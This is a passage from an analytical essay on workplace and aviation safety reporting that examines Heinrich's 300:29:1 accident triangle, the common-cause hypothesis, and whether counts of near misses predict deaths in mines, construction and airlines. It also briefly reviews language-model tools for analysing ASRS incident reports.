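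In their reply, *Opportunities for incident reporting*, Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens agreed that simply gathering more reports was the wrong aim. But they had analysed over 50,000 free-text reports from primary care in England and Wales, and thought large collections could still teach a lot if researchers studied the text properly. A further letter in the journal accepted that such methods can show which problems deserve investigation, but said that in many places collecting data still distracted people from acting on it. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) went further towards Macrae's view and suggested that reporting should mainly serve the local teams that provide care.

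The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wanted to treat the totals as a measure of safety. The harder question for Billings and Macrae is how to choose which problems to fix. The railroad sites could not fix everything that workers reported, and a narrative can show how an accident would happen without showing whether preventing it deserves money more than preventing ten others. Ranney and colleagues suggested that railroads set priorities with the help of data from outside C3RS, such as injury records. This only partly solves the problem, because outside records cover harm that has already happened and are weakest for rare disasters.

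### Delay, and machines that read

Reading reports closely takes time, which delays warnings. The Los Angeles controller's report of an event in April went out as an alert in mid-July. NASA takes between 30 and 90 days to process an ordinary railroad report, according to Multer and colleagues, and the railroad's own team may not meet for some time after that. The two crews at Dulles made their mistakes six weeks apart, so a warning this slow could easily have arrived after the crash. NASA now sends railroads a quick notice of urgent hazards, which can take up to five days.

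NASA deliberately holds every C3RS report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with a particular shift and work out who wrote it. Follow-up calls add to the delay, and only 50% to 60% of the people called respond.

NASA spends about $3 million a year on processing ASRS forms, or roughly $24 for each report it expects, which pays for little of an expert's time. Researchers have therefore tried using computers to do some of the reading. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies, more than half of which used ASRS data. In one, a language model answered about 70% of questions about the reports correctly. In another, an older statistical method agreed with an existing set of causal categories 44% of the time. Both methods predate the current generation of language models, so these figures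 are a poor guide to what machines can do now.

In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) built a system using 9,964 ASRS reports, a fifth of which they set aside for testing. The user names an outcome, such as a diverted flight, and a language model generates a list of factors that could lead to it, such as the weather and the part that failed, and a story that connects them. The system also shows the user the most similar real reports.

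The researchers used small models with up to about eight billion parameters. Their preferred version, which was given three real reports before it wrote each scenario, gave an invalid answer 13% of the time, for example by leaving out a required field or describing the wrong outcome. When a separate search program chose the factors and the model wrote only the story, no answers were invalid. The model's scenarios were about as realistic as those from earlier purpose-built programs, judged by how closely their factors matched the nearest real report in the test set.

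Scenarios score well on this measure if they resemble what people have already reported, so a real but unfamiliar hazard would score badly, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge. Their plausibility score also depends on whether a combination of factors has appeared in the reports at least once, so a combination seen once counts as much as one seen a thousand times. They say that the system does not predict how likely an event is. It might still help an analyst think of ways of failing that nobody has considered.

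Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but because they would work from the same reports, they could not recover events that nobody reported, supply the other crew's account or correct for pilots who wrote mainly to protect their licences. Automation could also discourage people from reporting. When NASA asked for public comments on its reporting systems in 2025, one person suggested using language models to summarise reports, while another warned that any automated processing would probably harm safety if it could not guarantee anonymity.

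AI may be most useful for deciding which reports a person should read first. Multer and colleagues suggested that NASA use it to scan new railroad reports for urgent hazards and pass those reports to an analyst immediately. Analysts could then see urgent reports sooner, though ordinary reports would still have to wait the 30 days.

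## Where did the ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 come from?

The idea that you can forecast large accidents by counting small ones is much older than ASRS. It owes most of its popularity to a triangle that Herbert William Heinrich published in 1931 in his book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. The triangle has 300 accidents without injury at the bottom, 29 minor injuries above them and one major injury at the top. The book went through four editions and safety managers still put the triangle on posters, but nobody seems to have found the data behind it.

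### An engineer at an insurance company

Heinrich was an engineer who served in the US Navy during the First World War and lectured on safety at New York University for more than 20 years, according to the blog post *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* (2016). He was assistant superintendent of the Travelers Insurance Company division that inspected customers' workplaces. In an early paper for other insurance specialists, *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he complained that the industry's records were of little use for preventing accidents. For example, if a worker removed the guard from a lathe against instructions and was hurt, the insurer filed the injury under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears, so an engineer who read the file would not learn that the lathe had had a guard.

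Heinrich also insisted on separating cause, accident and injury. If a worker does something unsafe, collides with a fixed object and breaks an arm, the unsafe act is the cause, the collision is the accident and the broken arm is the injury. So an accident in Heinrich's sense, unlike one in aviation law, need not hurt anyone. His later term "no-injury accident" roughly means a near miss. The paper contains no ratio, but separating accidents from injuries leads naturally to the question of how many accidents there are for each injury.

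### What Heinrich wrote

The American safety consultant Fred Manuele compared the four editions in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). In the first, Heinrich wrote that analysis "proves" that many accidents cause no injury for each one that does. He was more careful about the figures. "It is estimated", he wrote, that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury or lost time. His definitions hardly changed between editions:

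- A major injury is any case that someone reports to an insurer or to the state official in charge of compensation.
- A minor injury is a scratch, bruise or cut that needs only first aid.
- A no-injury accident is an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that would probably cause injury or property damage.

"Major" is a misleading word for the first group. Heinrich noted that most of these injuries were not deaths, fractures or amputations, and that some involved no time off work. A cut that needed a few stitches would qualify if the employer claimed for it. His triangle therefore gives no ratio of near misses to deaths, although people often use it that way. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that a year with one death and 30 injuries serious enough for time off had confirmed Heinrich's figures. By Heinrich's definitions all 31 were major injuries, so his ratio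 would imply 899 minor injuries and 9,300 no-injury accidents.

Heinrich changed how he described what the 330 accidents had in common, and he may have changed his mind about it. He also changed his description of the study behind them.

| Edition | What the 330 accidents share | Heinrich's description of his study |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | The same cause | "most interesting and absorbing" |
| 1941 | They are similar and of the same kind | Unchanged |
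| 1950 | They are of the same kind and involve the same person | Unchanged |
| 1959 | They are of the same kind and involve the same person | "over 5,000 cases" |

In the last two editions, the ratio describes something like one worker slipping on the same wet floor 330 times. It does not apply to a factory's yearly total of slips, dropped tools and cut fingers, which involve different people and different kinds of accident. Later readers mostly dropped this restriction. In a graphic on the U.S. Air Force's *Too many incidents* page, for example, Heinrich's estimate for one person's repeated accident becomes a forecast that 29 minor injuries will occur for every 300 near misses "in the workplace".

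Heinrich does not seem to have thought of the ratio as a law. The blog post *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a close reading of the 1941 edition, notes that he expected the exact number of no-injury accidents would never be known. Twenty pages later he gave another ratio, 1 to 82 to 2,553. Under that ratio, an accident is about one-eighth as likely to end in a major injury as it is under 300 to 29 to 1.

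But he did encourage some of the misreading. In 1931 he told readers that a careless act occurs about 300 times "before" a serious injury results, as if the first 299 were safe. If each act has a 1 in 300 chance of causing a serious injury, there is about a 50% chance that the first one will happen by the 208th act.

All four editions also include the claim that minor injuries hold the most valuable clues to the causes of accidents. Heinrich thought prevention was "misdirected" when it relied mainly on studying major accidents. The claim is about finding failure mechanisms and doesn't depend on the ratio, so it could be true even if he had invented the 300.

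### The missing study

Heinrich's best-documented sample consisted of 12,000 closed insurance claims, chosen at random, and 63,000 cases from the records of plant owners. He used these 75,000 cases to classify causes, and they led to his other famous figure, that unsafe acts by people cause 88% of accidents. For the triangle he mentioned only the "absorbing" study, though readers can easily mistake the 75,000 cases for its source. He admitted that there were few data on minor injuries, "to say nothing of no-injury accidents". Ordinary claim files could not have supplied the 300 no-injury accidents, because people don't claim compensation for accidents that did no harm.

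Manuele tried to find the original research and failed. Dan Petersen, who produced a fifth edition of the book with Nestor Roos, told him that they had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele doubts that a suitable database ever existed. If Heinrich's 5,000 cases followed his own ratio, more than 4,500 were accidents without injury. Companies rarely recorded such accidents, and Heinrich would have had to sort them all by type and by person. The number of cases first appeared 28 years after the ratio, which also looks suspicious.

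Manuele is right that nobody should rely on the figures, but his calculation assumes that the 5,000 cases included all three kinds of accident. Heinrich might instead have started with 5,000 injuries and then asked, or guessed, how often the same thing had happened to the same worker without harm. This is speculation, but it would explain why he called the ratio an estimate and later specified "the same person". It would also mean that the 300 came from workers' memories or Heinrich's judgement.

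The figures are weak on Manuele's reading too. In Heinrich's proportions, 5,000 accidents would include only about 15 major injuries. With so few, chance could produce that number if the true proportion were anywhere from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 600.

Manuele also asks what the ratio would mean for a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Taken literally, the worker would have ten chances in eleven of being unhurt. Heinrich's second ratio suggests that he knew the proportions varied, but his description of the 330 accidents makes no exception for falls from a height.

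### Heinrich's defenders

In a 2012 reply to Manuele, which Rebbitt (2014) summarises in *Pyramid Power*, Paul Difford objected that no research had shown Heinrich to be wrong. This is a weak defence, because whoever publishes a figure should be able to support it, and it is hard to refute a study that nobody can see. Difford's other argument is better. He agreed that no universal ratio would fit a particular industry or company, but thought people had missed Heinrich's main point, that investigators should look for causes that accidents share. Researchers don't need Heinrich's files to test whether harmless and serious accidents do share causes.

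The safety writer Carsten Busch has done the most to recover what Heinrich said. For his master's thesis, *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (2019), he tracked down work by Heinrich that had not been available to safety researchers. He then examined how writers in the "new view" of safety, who urge investigators to find out why a decision made sense to the person who made it, treat Heinrich. He found that they rarely did this for Heinrich. They attributed claims to him without good evidence and picked out the passages that suited them, partly because a new movement needed a villain. According to the publisher's description of Busch's later book, *Preventing Industrial Accidents* (2021), few people who discuss Heinrich's ideas have read him.

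Busch's criticism is fair to Heinrich, and the Air Force graphic shows why it was needed, but it does not add any support for the ratio. The charge that critics have not read Heinrich also fits Manuele poorly, since he quotes Heinrich at length from every edition.

### Later ratios

Other researchers have since produced ratios from larger samples. Frank Bird, who ran safety at the Lukens Steel Company in Pennsylvania before he moved to the Insurance Company of North America, produced the best known. Two of his colleagues, Germain and Clark (2007), described the samples for both his studies in a tribute to him. Rebbitt collected most of the other figures in the table, including those from a 1993 study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain.

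| Study | Records | Event at the top | Events below, for each one at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Unknown | Injury reported to an insurer or the state | 29 first-aid injuries, 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, 1959–65 | 90,000 incidents at Lukens Steel | Disabling injury | 100 minor injuries, 500 cases of property damage |
| Bird, 1969 | 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies | Major injury | 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage, 600 events with no injury or damage |
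| Fletcher, 1972 | 50 plants of one multinational | Major injury | 19 minor injuries, 175 near misses or cases of damage only |
| Tye, 1975 | Reports from 2,000 enterprises | Death | 3 minor injuries, 50 first-aid cases, 80 cases of property damage, 400 events without injury |
| HSE, 1993 | One North Sea oil platform | Reportable injury | 4 other injuries, 126 accidents without injury |
| HSE, 1993 | One construction site | Reportable injury | 56 other injuries, 3,569 accidents without injury |

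Bird's 1969 sample of 1.75 million accidents probably doesn't support the 600. If the sample had included events without injury or damage in that proportion, the companies would have had to report more than 1.6 million such events, which is hard to believe. Germain and Clark do not explain the 600, but it probably came from somewhere else, perhaps from interviews with workers.

Bird's two studies also produced different ratios. He found 100 minor injuries for each disabling one at Lukens, but only ten for each major one across the 297 companies. The steelworks may have kept better first-aid records, or Bird may have defined serious injuries differently in the two studies.

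The entry for Tye is doubtful for another reason. Rebbitt also gives British survey figures for 1995–96, in which there were 207 major injuries for every death. Tye is very unlikely to have found only three minor injuries per death, so his top layer probably included serious injuries as well as deaths.

To work out what accidents cost, HSE studied a construction site, a creamery, a transport company, an oil platform and a hospital. None of them had a death or a major loss during the study, as The Herald reported at the time, so the ratios can't show how many small events go with a disaster. The ratios also varied widely between workplaces. For each reportable injury, the construction site had 28 times as many accidents without injury as the oil platform. The hospital had 195 such accidents per reportable injury, and the creamery had about 148. (Rebbitt's table has 48 for food manufacturing,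 but that does not fit the overall ratio he gives beneath it.) Even so, a 2017 factsheet from the IET, a professional body for engineers, says there may "typically" be several hundred non-injury accidents for each injury that keeps someone off work for more than three days.

### What belongs in the bottom layer

Some of this variation comes from differences between workplaces, and some from the choice of what to count. Suppose a crane drops a load next to a worker and the load breaks. Heinrich would count this as a no-injury accident, Bird would put it among his 30 cases of property damage, and HSE would count it because it cost money. HSE says it treats such events like injuries because they could have hurt someone and because, in its view, the same management failures cause both.

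If the load lands on sand and nothing breaks, Heinrich would still count it, and Bird would move it to his 600. There is little reason to include it in a study of costs, although the worker came just as close to being killed. United's early descent into Dulles in October 1974 was this kind of event, since it damaged nothing.

If the worker walks under the load and it stays on the hook, none of the three would count it. But ConocoPhillips Marine published a pyramid in 2003 that has a layer for "at-risk behaviors" below near misses, with 300,000 at-risk behaviors and 3,000 near misses for each death. Rebbitt's copy marks both numbers as estimates. The names of the layers also vary. Rebbitt lists Bird's 30 events as property damage in a table but calls them near misses in a drawing on the next page.

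The choice of event at the top matters just as much. In the British figures for 1995–96, there were about 1,600 deaths, major injuries and absences of three days or more for every death. If the top of the pyramid were this wider group instead of deaths alone, the ratio of each lower layer to the top would be about 1,600 times smaller for the same accidents.

Each of these choices also changes the chance of progression, because that chance is calculated from the same counts. Heinrich's triangle implies that one accident in 330 ends in a major injury. In 1959 he suggested that 500 to 1,000 unsafe acts or exposures to dangerous machinery might come before just one of the 300 narrow escapes, though he conceded that nobody had done the research. If that many came before each escape, there would be 150,000 to 300,000 of them for every major injury. A factory's calculated chance could therefore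 drop from one in 330 to less than one in 150,000 if supervisors also started recording unsafe acts, even if nothing changed on the shop floor.

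## Do minor events and serious accidents have the same causes?

The common-cause hypothesis is that harmless events and serious accidents of a given kind have the same causes. If so, near misses could help explain accidents even if Heinrich's ratio were wrong for every workplace. Heinrich believed the hypothesis in 1931 and published a chart to support it. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) describes how Heinrich assigned each of 50,000 accidents a single cause, such as faulty instruction or poor discipline, and found much the same mix of causes among major injuries, minor injuries and accidents without injury. Later editions of his book omitted the chart without explanation. By 1980, Petersen and Roos had taken over the book, which now stated that severe and minor injuries have different causes.

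### Causes and ratios

Near-miss reporting depends on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and accidents have the same causes. A train that passes a red signal may come to no harm where no other train can cross its path, but at a junction it may hit another train. If drivers pass red signals for the same reason in both places, an investigator who finds that reason after the harmless event can help prevent the crash at the junction.

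A steady ratio of minor events to serious accidents would not be enough to show that they share causes. Suppose a factory has about 300 slips on wet floors and one serious electric shock every year. The ratio stays at about 300 to 1, but drying the floors would not prevent the shock.

Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf argued in 2004 that critics of Heinrich had confused the causes of accidents with the ratio of minor accidents to serious ones. For example, Saloniemi and Oksanen found in 1998 that the death rate in Finnish construction rose when building declined, and concluded that fatal accidents have causes of their own. But their data covered accident rates and the economy, not causes. Some of Heinrich's supporters had been just as careless. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 408 major injuries with 6,435 minor ones at a Shell site in Texas, and found that workers had been doing similar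 things before both kinds of injury. Assembling or dismantling equipment, for instance, came before 29% of the major injuries and 28% of the minor ones. Wright objected that an activity is not a cause. Two people can be hurt while dismantling a pump, one because a spanner slipped and the other because nobody had switched off the power.

Wright correctly separated the two questions but overstated the case by saying that causes have no bearing on the ratio. In its weak form, the common cause hypothesis says that whatever causes serious accidents also causes some harmless events. The strict form adds that each cause accounts for the same share of harmless events as of serious accidents.

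Suppose, for simplicity, that every event has one cause, and that poor training causes 20% of near misses and 20% of deaths. Better training could then cut both by up to 20% without changing the ratio between them. If poor training causes 20% of near misses but only 2% of deaths, the events it causes are about a tenth as deadly as the average event, and a manager who concentrates on training because poor training is so common will save few lives. The strict form therefore implies that an event's chance of progression is the same whatever its cause. The weak form is enough for an investigator who only wants to find out how an accident could happen.

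### A test on a British railway

Wright tested something close to the strict form on 240 incidents at one British train company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused only damage and 198 were near misses. The records came from the company's formal inquiries, its shorter investigations of trains that passed red signals, and drivers' reports to CIRAS, a confidential reporting system.

Wright drew a diagram of how each incident had developed and chose its causes from a list of 21. The list had four groups: equipment, the actions of front-line staff, local factors such as training and maintenance, and more distant factors such as procedures and staffing. Wright assigned causes 750 times in all. When two people coded 14 of the incidents separately, they agreed on 78% of the causes.

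Incidents with deaths or injuries had an average of 4.6 identified causes, compared with 2.9 for near misses. Because deeper investigations tend to find more causes, Wright compared each cause's share of the total at each level of severity. The shares did not differ significantly for any of the four groups of causes, and differed significantly for only three of the 21 individual causes. Wright concluded that the results gave "qualified support" to the hypothesis.

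| Cause | Share of all causes in incidents with death or injury | Share of all causes in near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors (misjudging an unfamiliar situation) | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| All three | About 35% | About 10% |

Although only three of the 21 causes differed, they made up about a third of the causes in incidents where someone was hurt and only a tenth in near misses. Wright had also set a stricter threshold for significance than the usual 5%, because running many tests produces some false alarms. This is normal practice, but here it favoured the hypothesis, which predicts no difference. At the usual threshold, two of the four groups of causes (equipment and the group that includes training) would also have differed. The study had only 17 incidents in which anyone was hurt, so it could easily have missed other differences.

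The differences that Wright did find may partly reflect who investigated. Panels of senior railway managers examined all 17 of the worst incidents, and Wright suspected that managers tend to look for faults in training and procedures. Most of the near misses came from drivers' own reports or from brief inquiries by a driver's manager, and drivers may never learn that they misunderstood a situation.

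The study therefore gives little support to the strict form and more to the weak one. Training came up about four times among the 198 near misses. A manager who ranked causes by frequency might have ignored it, but a careful reader of the reports could have noticed the problem before anyone was hurt.

*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) later tested the hypothesis on cases in which Dutch trains had passed red signals, and found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses. Because all the events were of one kind, this was probably the test the hypothesis was most likely to pass.

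### Fatal accidents in Finland and the Netherlands

A Finnish team, Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992), reached the opposite conclusion in *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*. They studied 99 serious accidents on site, 20 of them fatal. The fatal accidents differed from the others in both their type and the factors behind them, which the team took as support for Petersen's view that minor and major injuries have different causes.

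However, the differences were not large. According to figures that Wright reproduces, work habits made up 17% of the factors in non-fatal accidents and 11% in fatal ones, while organisational factors made up 7% and 11%. None of the other 12 factors differed by more than three percentage points. All three of Wright's exceptions had wider gaps than any of these, yet Wright supported the hypothesis and the Finnish team rejected it. They seem to have disagreed mostly about how similar two sets of causes must be to count as the same. The Finnish study also compared deaths with accidents that were serious or obviously could have been, so it provides little evidence about trivial events.

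The difference in types of accident is easier to confirm. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) point out that European and Dutch statistics on construction also show different mixes of accidents among fatal and non-fatal cases. In the American figures that Petersen and Roos had used, handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities, while electricity accounted for 13% of these severe cases and hardly any lesser injuries. Such figures refute the strict form for a workplace as a whole, but not the weak form for a single hazard, because people who survive an electric shock may have touched a live wire for the same reasons as those who die.

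To test that, researchers have to compare accidents that involve the same hazard. The Dutch public health institute RIVM has a database, Storybuilder, that sorts about 26,000 accidents into 36 types, such as falls from height and explosions. Coders record each accident as a sequence of events and failed barriers, so researchers can follow many accidents through the same steps (Bellamy, 2018, *The use of the STORYBUILDER database*). In a 2015 paper, Linda Bellamy compared fatal with non-fatal workplace accidents, and workplace accidents with major chemical ones. She concluded that the smaller accidents can help people prevent the larger ones, but only if both involve the same type of hazard.

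Unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale shows why the condition matters. At one Dutch chemical plant, almost all the injuries that kept people off work happened away from the chemical process, for example while people were walking around the site or using the stairs. The plant's managers could learn a lot from those injuries about the risks of using stairs, but very little about the risk of explosions. They might learn much more about that risk from a small leak that burns one fitter.

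The Dutch evidence comes from accidents that inspectors investigated, so it includes few events that did no harm. By 2018 the database included more than 30,000 workplace accidents but only 59 near misses, all from one company that handled hazardous chemicals. It is therefore stronger evidence that small accidents resemble large ones than that near misses resemble large accidents.

Even when minor and serious events involve the same hazard, their causes may differ. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* (2019) compared air traffic incidents at two levels of severity. Some causes appeared only in the less severe class, while others appeared in both but led to them through different events. A fix aimed at one of those events might therefore prevent the milder incidents but not the worse ones. Because two events can share the same causes and still differ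 in how those causes combine, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, restated the hypothesis in terms of similar networks of factors.

### Which minor events could have killed someone?

Hale suggested that only some near misses could ever become serious, and that only those are likely to share causes with serious accidents. A worker whose foot breaks under a forklift truck was in real danger of dying, unlike one who breaks a foot by stepping on a stone in the car park. The two injuries look identical in US injury records, but the events differ in potential severity, the worst harm that an event could realistically have caused.

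The forklift example comes from *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a 2015 article by Donald Martin and Alison Black that the American Society of Safety Professionals has since reissued. They studied seven multinational companies, in industries from mining to food service, because minor injuries had been falling much faster than deaths. The companies supplied written accounts of serious injuries, lesser injuries and near misses from 2008 and 2009. Martin and Black left out strains and similar injuries, as well as disasters that killed several people.

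Raters classified a case as having serious potential if it had killed or gravely injured someone, or could "reasonably and realistically" do so if it happened again. Decision rules helped them apply this test, and they agreed more than 90% of the time. About 21% of reported cases had serious potential. Among injuries that had not been serious, the share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another.

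The causes also looked very different. In a sample of 90 cases, failures in the procedures around life-saving rules, such as those for working at height, accounted for 42% of the cases with serious potential and none of the others. Various other human factors accounted for 11% of the cases with serious potential and 74% of the others. Martin and Black concluded that preventing the 79% of cases without serious potential was unlikely to prevent serious ones.

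That advice is sensible, but their evidence for different causes is partly circular. Companies write life-saving rules for the tasks most likely to kill people, so a case in which such a rule failed will almost automatically count as potentially fatal. Their statistical model for telling the two kinds of case apart was right 78% of the time, but 70% of the cases were potentially serious, so labelling every case that way would have been nearly as accurate.

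Martin and Black also grouped cases that had caused serious harm with cases that only could have, so they could not test whether potentially serious near misses have the same causes as real disasters. That is the most important question for a near-miss programme. A 1998 study of blood transfusion by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer came closer to answering it. They rated near misses by the harm that could have followed and compared them with events that had caused that level of harm. The broad causes did not differ significantly at the two higher levels, but they did at the lowest. This fits Hale's suggestion, although they used a very strict threshold for significance, which again makes it easy to find no difference.

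Judging potential severity is harder than the 90% agreement suggests. The raters applied the rules consistently, but nobody can check what would have happened if the forklift had been a metre to the left. Some of the accounts the raters read were only a few sentences long. In Britain, CIRAS asked drivers to rate their own reports, and the drivers thought a third of the incidents could have killed someone. Wright suspected that they wanted their reports taken seriously or were imagining every safeguard failing at once. A rating scale for the staff who ran CIRAS also proved unreliable.

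Laitinen (1984), in *Determining risk potential through accidents and near-accidents*, found more encouraging results at a Finnish steel factory, where ratings of potential severity were reasonably reliable. Raters judged that about 10% of accidents, and about 60% of the near accidents that workers chose to report, could have caused death or very severe permanent disability. The workers had apparently filtered out many of the less serious events themselves by reporting the ones that frightened them.

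### Two hazards in one pyramid

In an invented example, a company's workers have 10,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and 100 events in high-energy work, such as lifting loads by crane, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The company should expect one death a year from slips and five from high-energy work, a difference it could miss if it counted all its events together.

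The company's safety manager sees only 10,100 events and six deaths, or one death for every 1,683 events. If the company halves the number of slips, the manager will expect deaths to halve too.

| | Events a year | Expected deaths | Manager's forecast of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,100 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Half as many slips | 5,100 (−50%) | 5.5 (−8%) | 3.0 |
| Half as many high-energy events | 10,050 (−0.5%) | 3.5 (−42%) | 6.0 |

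The campaign against slips looks very successful, but it saves only one life every two years. Halving the high-energy events saves five times as many lives, but the manager might well cancel that effort because it hardly changes the total number of incidents.

Hale proposed a separate pyramid for each type of event, which removes the error in this example. One pyramid has one death for every 10,000 slips, and the other has one death for every 20 high-energy events. With half as many slips, the forecasts are 0.5 and 5 deaths, for the correct total of 5.5.

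The example also helps explain why the studies disagree. High-energy work causes 1% of the events but 83% of the deaths. A researcher who pooled all the events would therefore find that minor events and deaths have different causes, even though crane loads that fall harmlessly may fall for the same reasons as those that kill someone.

Rating each event by its potential severity is another way to separate the hazards, but even a small error rate matters when one hazard is so much more common. If raters recognised all 100 high-energy events but also marked 5% of the 10,000 slips as potentially fatal, 500 of the 600 events they flagged would be slips.

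It is also unclear how finely to divide the events. Wright noted that Hale had not defined how similar two events must be to belong in the same pyramid. Treating all trains that pass red signals as one type, for example, would combine different levels of danger, because the danger depends heavily on whether another train can cross the track ahead. Narrower types are more uniform but contain fewer events. If the company split its high-energy work into ten equally common tasks, it would have about ten events a year for each, and a typical task would have one death every two years. It could then take decades to learn which tasks were the most dangerous.

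## Do counts of minor events predict deaths and disasters?

Because any one company has few deaths, researchers can combine the records of many workplaces to test whether those with more minor events in one year have more deaths in the next. A large study of American mines found a weak link, while studies of construction companies and airlines found none.

### American mines

US mines have to report certain dangerous events even if nobody gets hurt. These include unplanned roof falls, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, combined these near misses with injury records from 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted each mine's events in one year and checked whether anyone died there the next year. Counting each year at each mine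 separately, 668 years had at least one death, or about three in every 1,000.

The results are odds ratios, so a value of 1.10 means that each extra event multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.10. When deaths are this rare, that is almost the same as raising the probability by 10%.

| Event in the previous year | Number recorded | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after allowing for hours worked and the other events |
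|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link between minor events and deaths seems to come from the size of the mine. A mine with 1,000 workers will have more cut hands than a quarry with five, and more deaths too, even if both are equally safe per hour worked. In the full model, doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a fatal year by about 70%, as much as about 27 extra near misses would. If a mine's chance of a fatal year is 3 in 1,000, one more near miss raises it to about 3.06 in 1,000.

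Near misses still predicted deaths after this adjustment, but the two lesser kinds of injury did not. This is surprising because injuries are closer to the top of Heinrich's triangle than near misses, so they should predict deaths better. Yorio and Moore suggest a possible reason. About 75% of the near misses were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed someone, while many of the injuries probably could not have been much worse. If so, the result supports counting events by their potential severity more than it supports the triangle.

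But the near misses may also have predicted deaths because a record of roof falls helps to identify underground mines. The model did not adjust for the type of mine, and 46% of the mines produced sand and gravel, which almost always comes from open pits with no roof to fall. If underground mining is more dangerous for other reasons as well, roof falls would predict deaths even if they never caused any. The study therefore cannot show that a mine would have fewer deaths if it reduced its near misses, although Yorio and Moore draw that conclusion.

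The pattern fit the accident triangle better when they grouped mines by the total number of working days lost. After they adjusted for hours worked, the odds of a year with at least one death were 2.7 times as high at mines that had lost more than 100 days as at mines that had lost none. Losing 16 days or fewer made no difference. However, they chose these groups after trying several others, which tends to exaggerate such patterns.

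Yorio and Moore reject any fixed ratio between minor and fatal events, though they calculate from the unadjusted figures that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury. The number should be about 25, because odds ratios multiply. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later paper from the same research programme, again concluded that less severe incidents can predict deaths at individual mines, with "significant nuances and caveats". It used the same government databases, so it is not independent confirmation.

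### Construction companies and airlines

Construction companies often judge their safety by the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). This is the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 people work in a year. A cut that needs four stitches counts the same as a death, and near misses do not count at all. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths at ten companies.

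They also found that the rate is very imprecise. A company with seven recordable injuries in 980,000 hours would report a rate of 1.4, but its underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.69 to 2.95. In an earlier version of the paper, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) attributed 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate to chance. They needed at least 100 months of a company's figures to predict its later figures reasonably well. If last year's injury rate predicts this year's so poorly, it is unlikely to predict deaths well, since they are much rarer.

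The finding about deaths is hard to evaluate, though. The 2020 version doesn't report the strength of the association, so readers cannot tell whether the study had enough data to rule out a modest link or too little to detect one. It also reports 3.26 trillion hours of work over 15 years, which would require about 109 million full-time workers across ten companies. The true figure may be 3.26 billion hours, or an average of about 11,000 workers per company.

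In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), the statisticians Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the risk of death on major US airlines with the airlines' rates of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. They defined the risk of death as the probability that a passenger who picked one of an airline's flights at random would die on it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the risk of death and the rate of non-fatal events rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

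| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to be slightly safer for passengers. Barnett and Wang concluded that non-fatal events do not help measure current safety, but thought safety staff should still learn what they can from each one.

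The correlations are probably too weak to show anything about individual airlines. Barnett and Wang did not test their significance, and with ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to pass the usual test. They also found that the differences in risk between the large established US airlines could easily have been due to chance, because those airlines had only 15 fatal accidents on domestic flights from 1987 to 1996. USAir's passengers faced about five times the risk of the other airlines' passengers in that decade, but about a fifth of the others' risk in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, there was no real difference in risk for their incident rates to predict.

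Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, offers a better argument against counting all accidents together. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with no deaths. This counts as an accident, but many people found it reassuring. If an airline gets better at saving aircraft in trouble, some accidents that would have been fatal become non-fatal, so its non-fatal accident rate rises as its passengers become safer. This might explain why the correlation was most negative for serious accidents.

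Accident rates and the risk to passengers may also have moved in opposite directions over time. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. From 1987 to 2006, years with more accidents per departure were slightly safer for passengers, but the correlation was only −0.18, which could easily be chance with only 20 years of data.

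### Why the studies disagree
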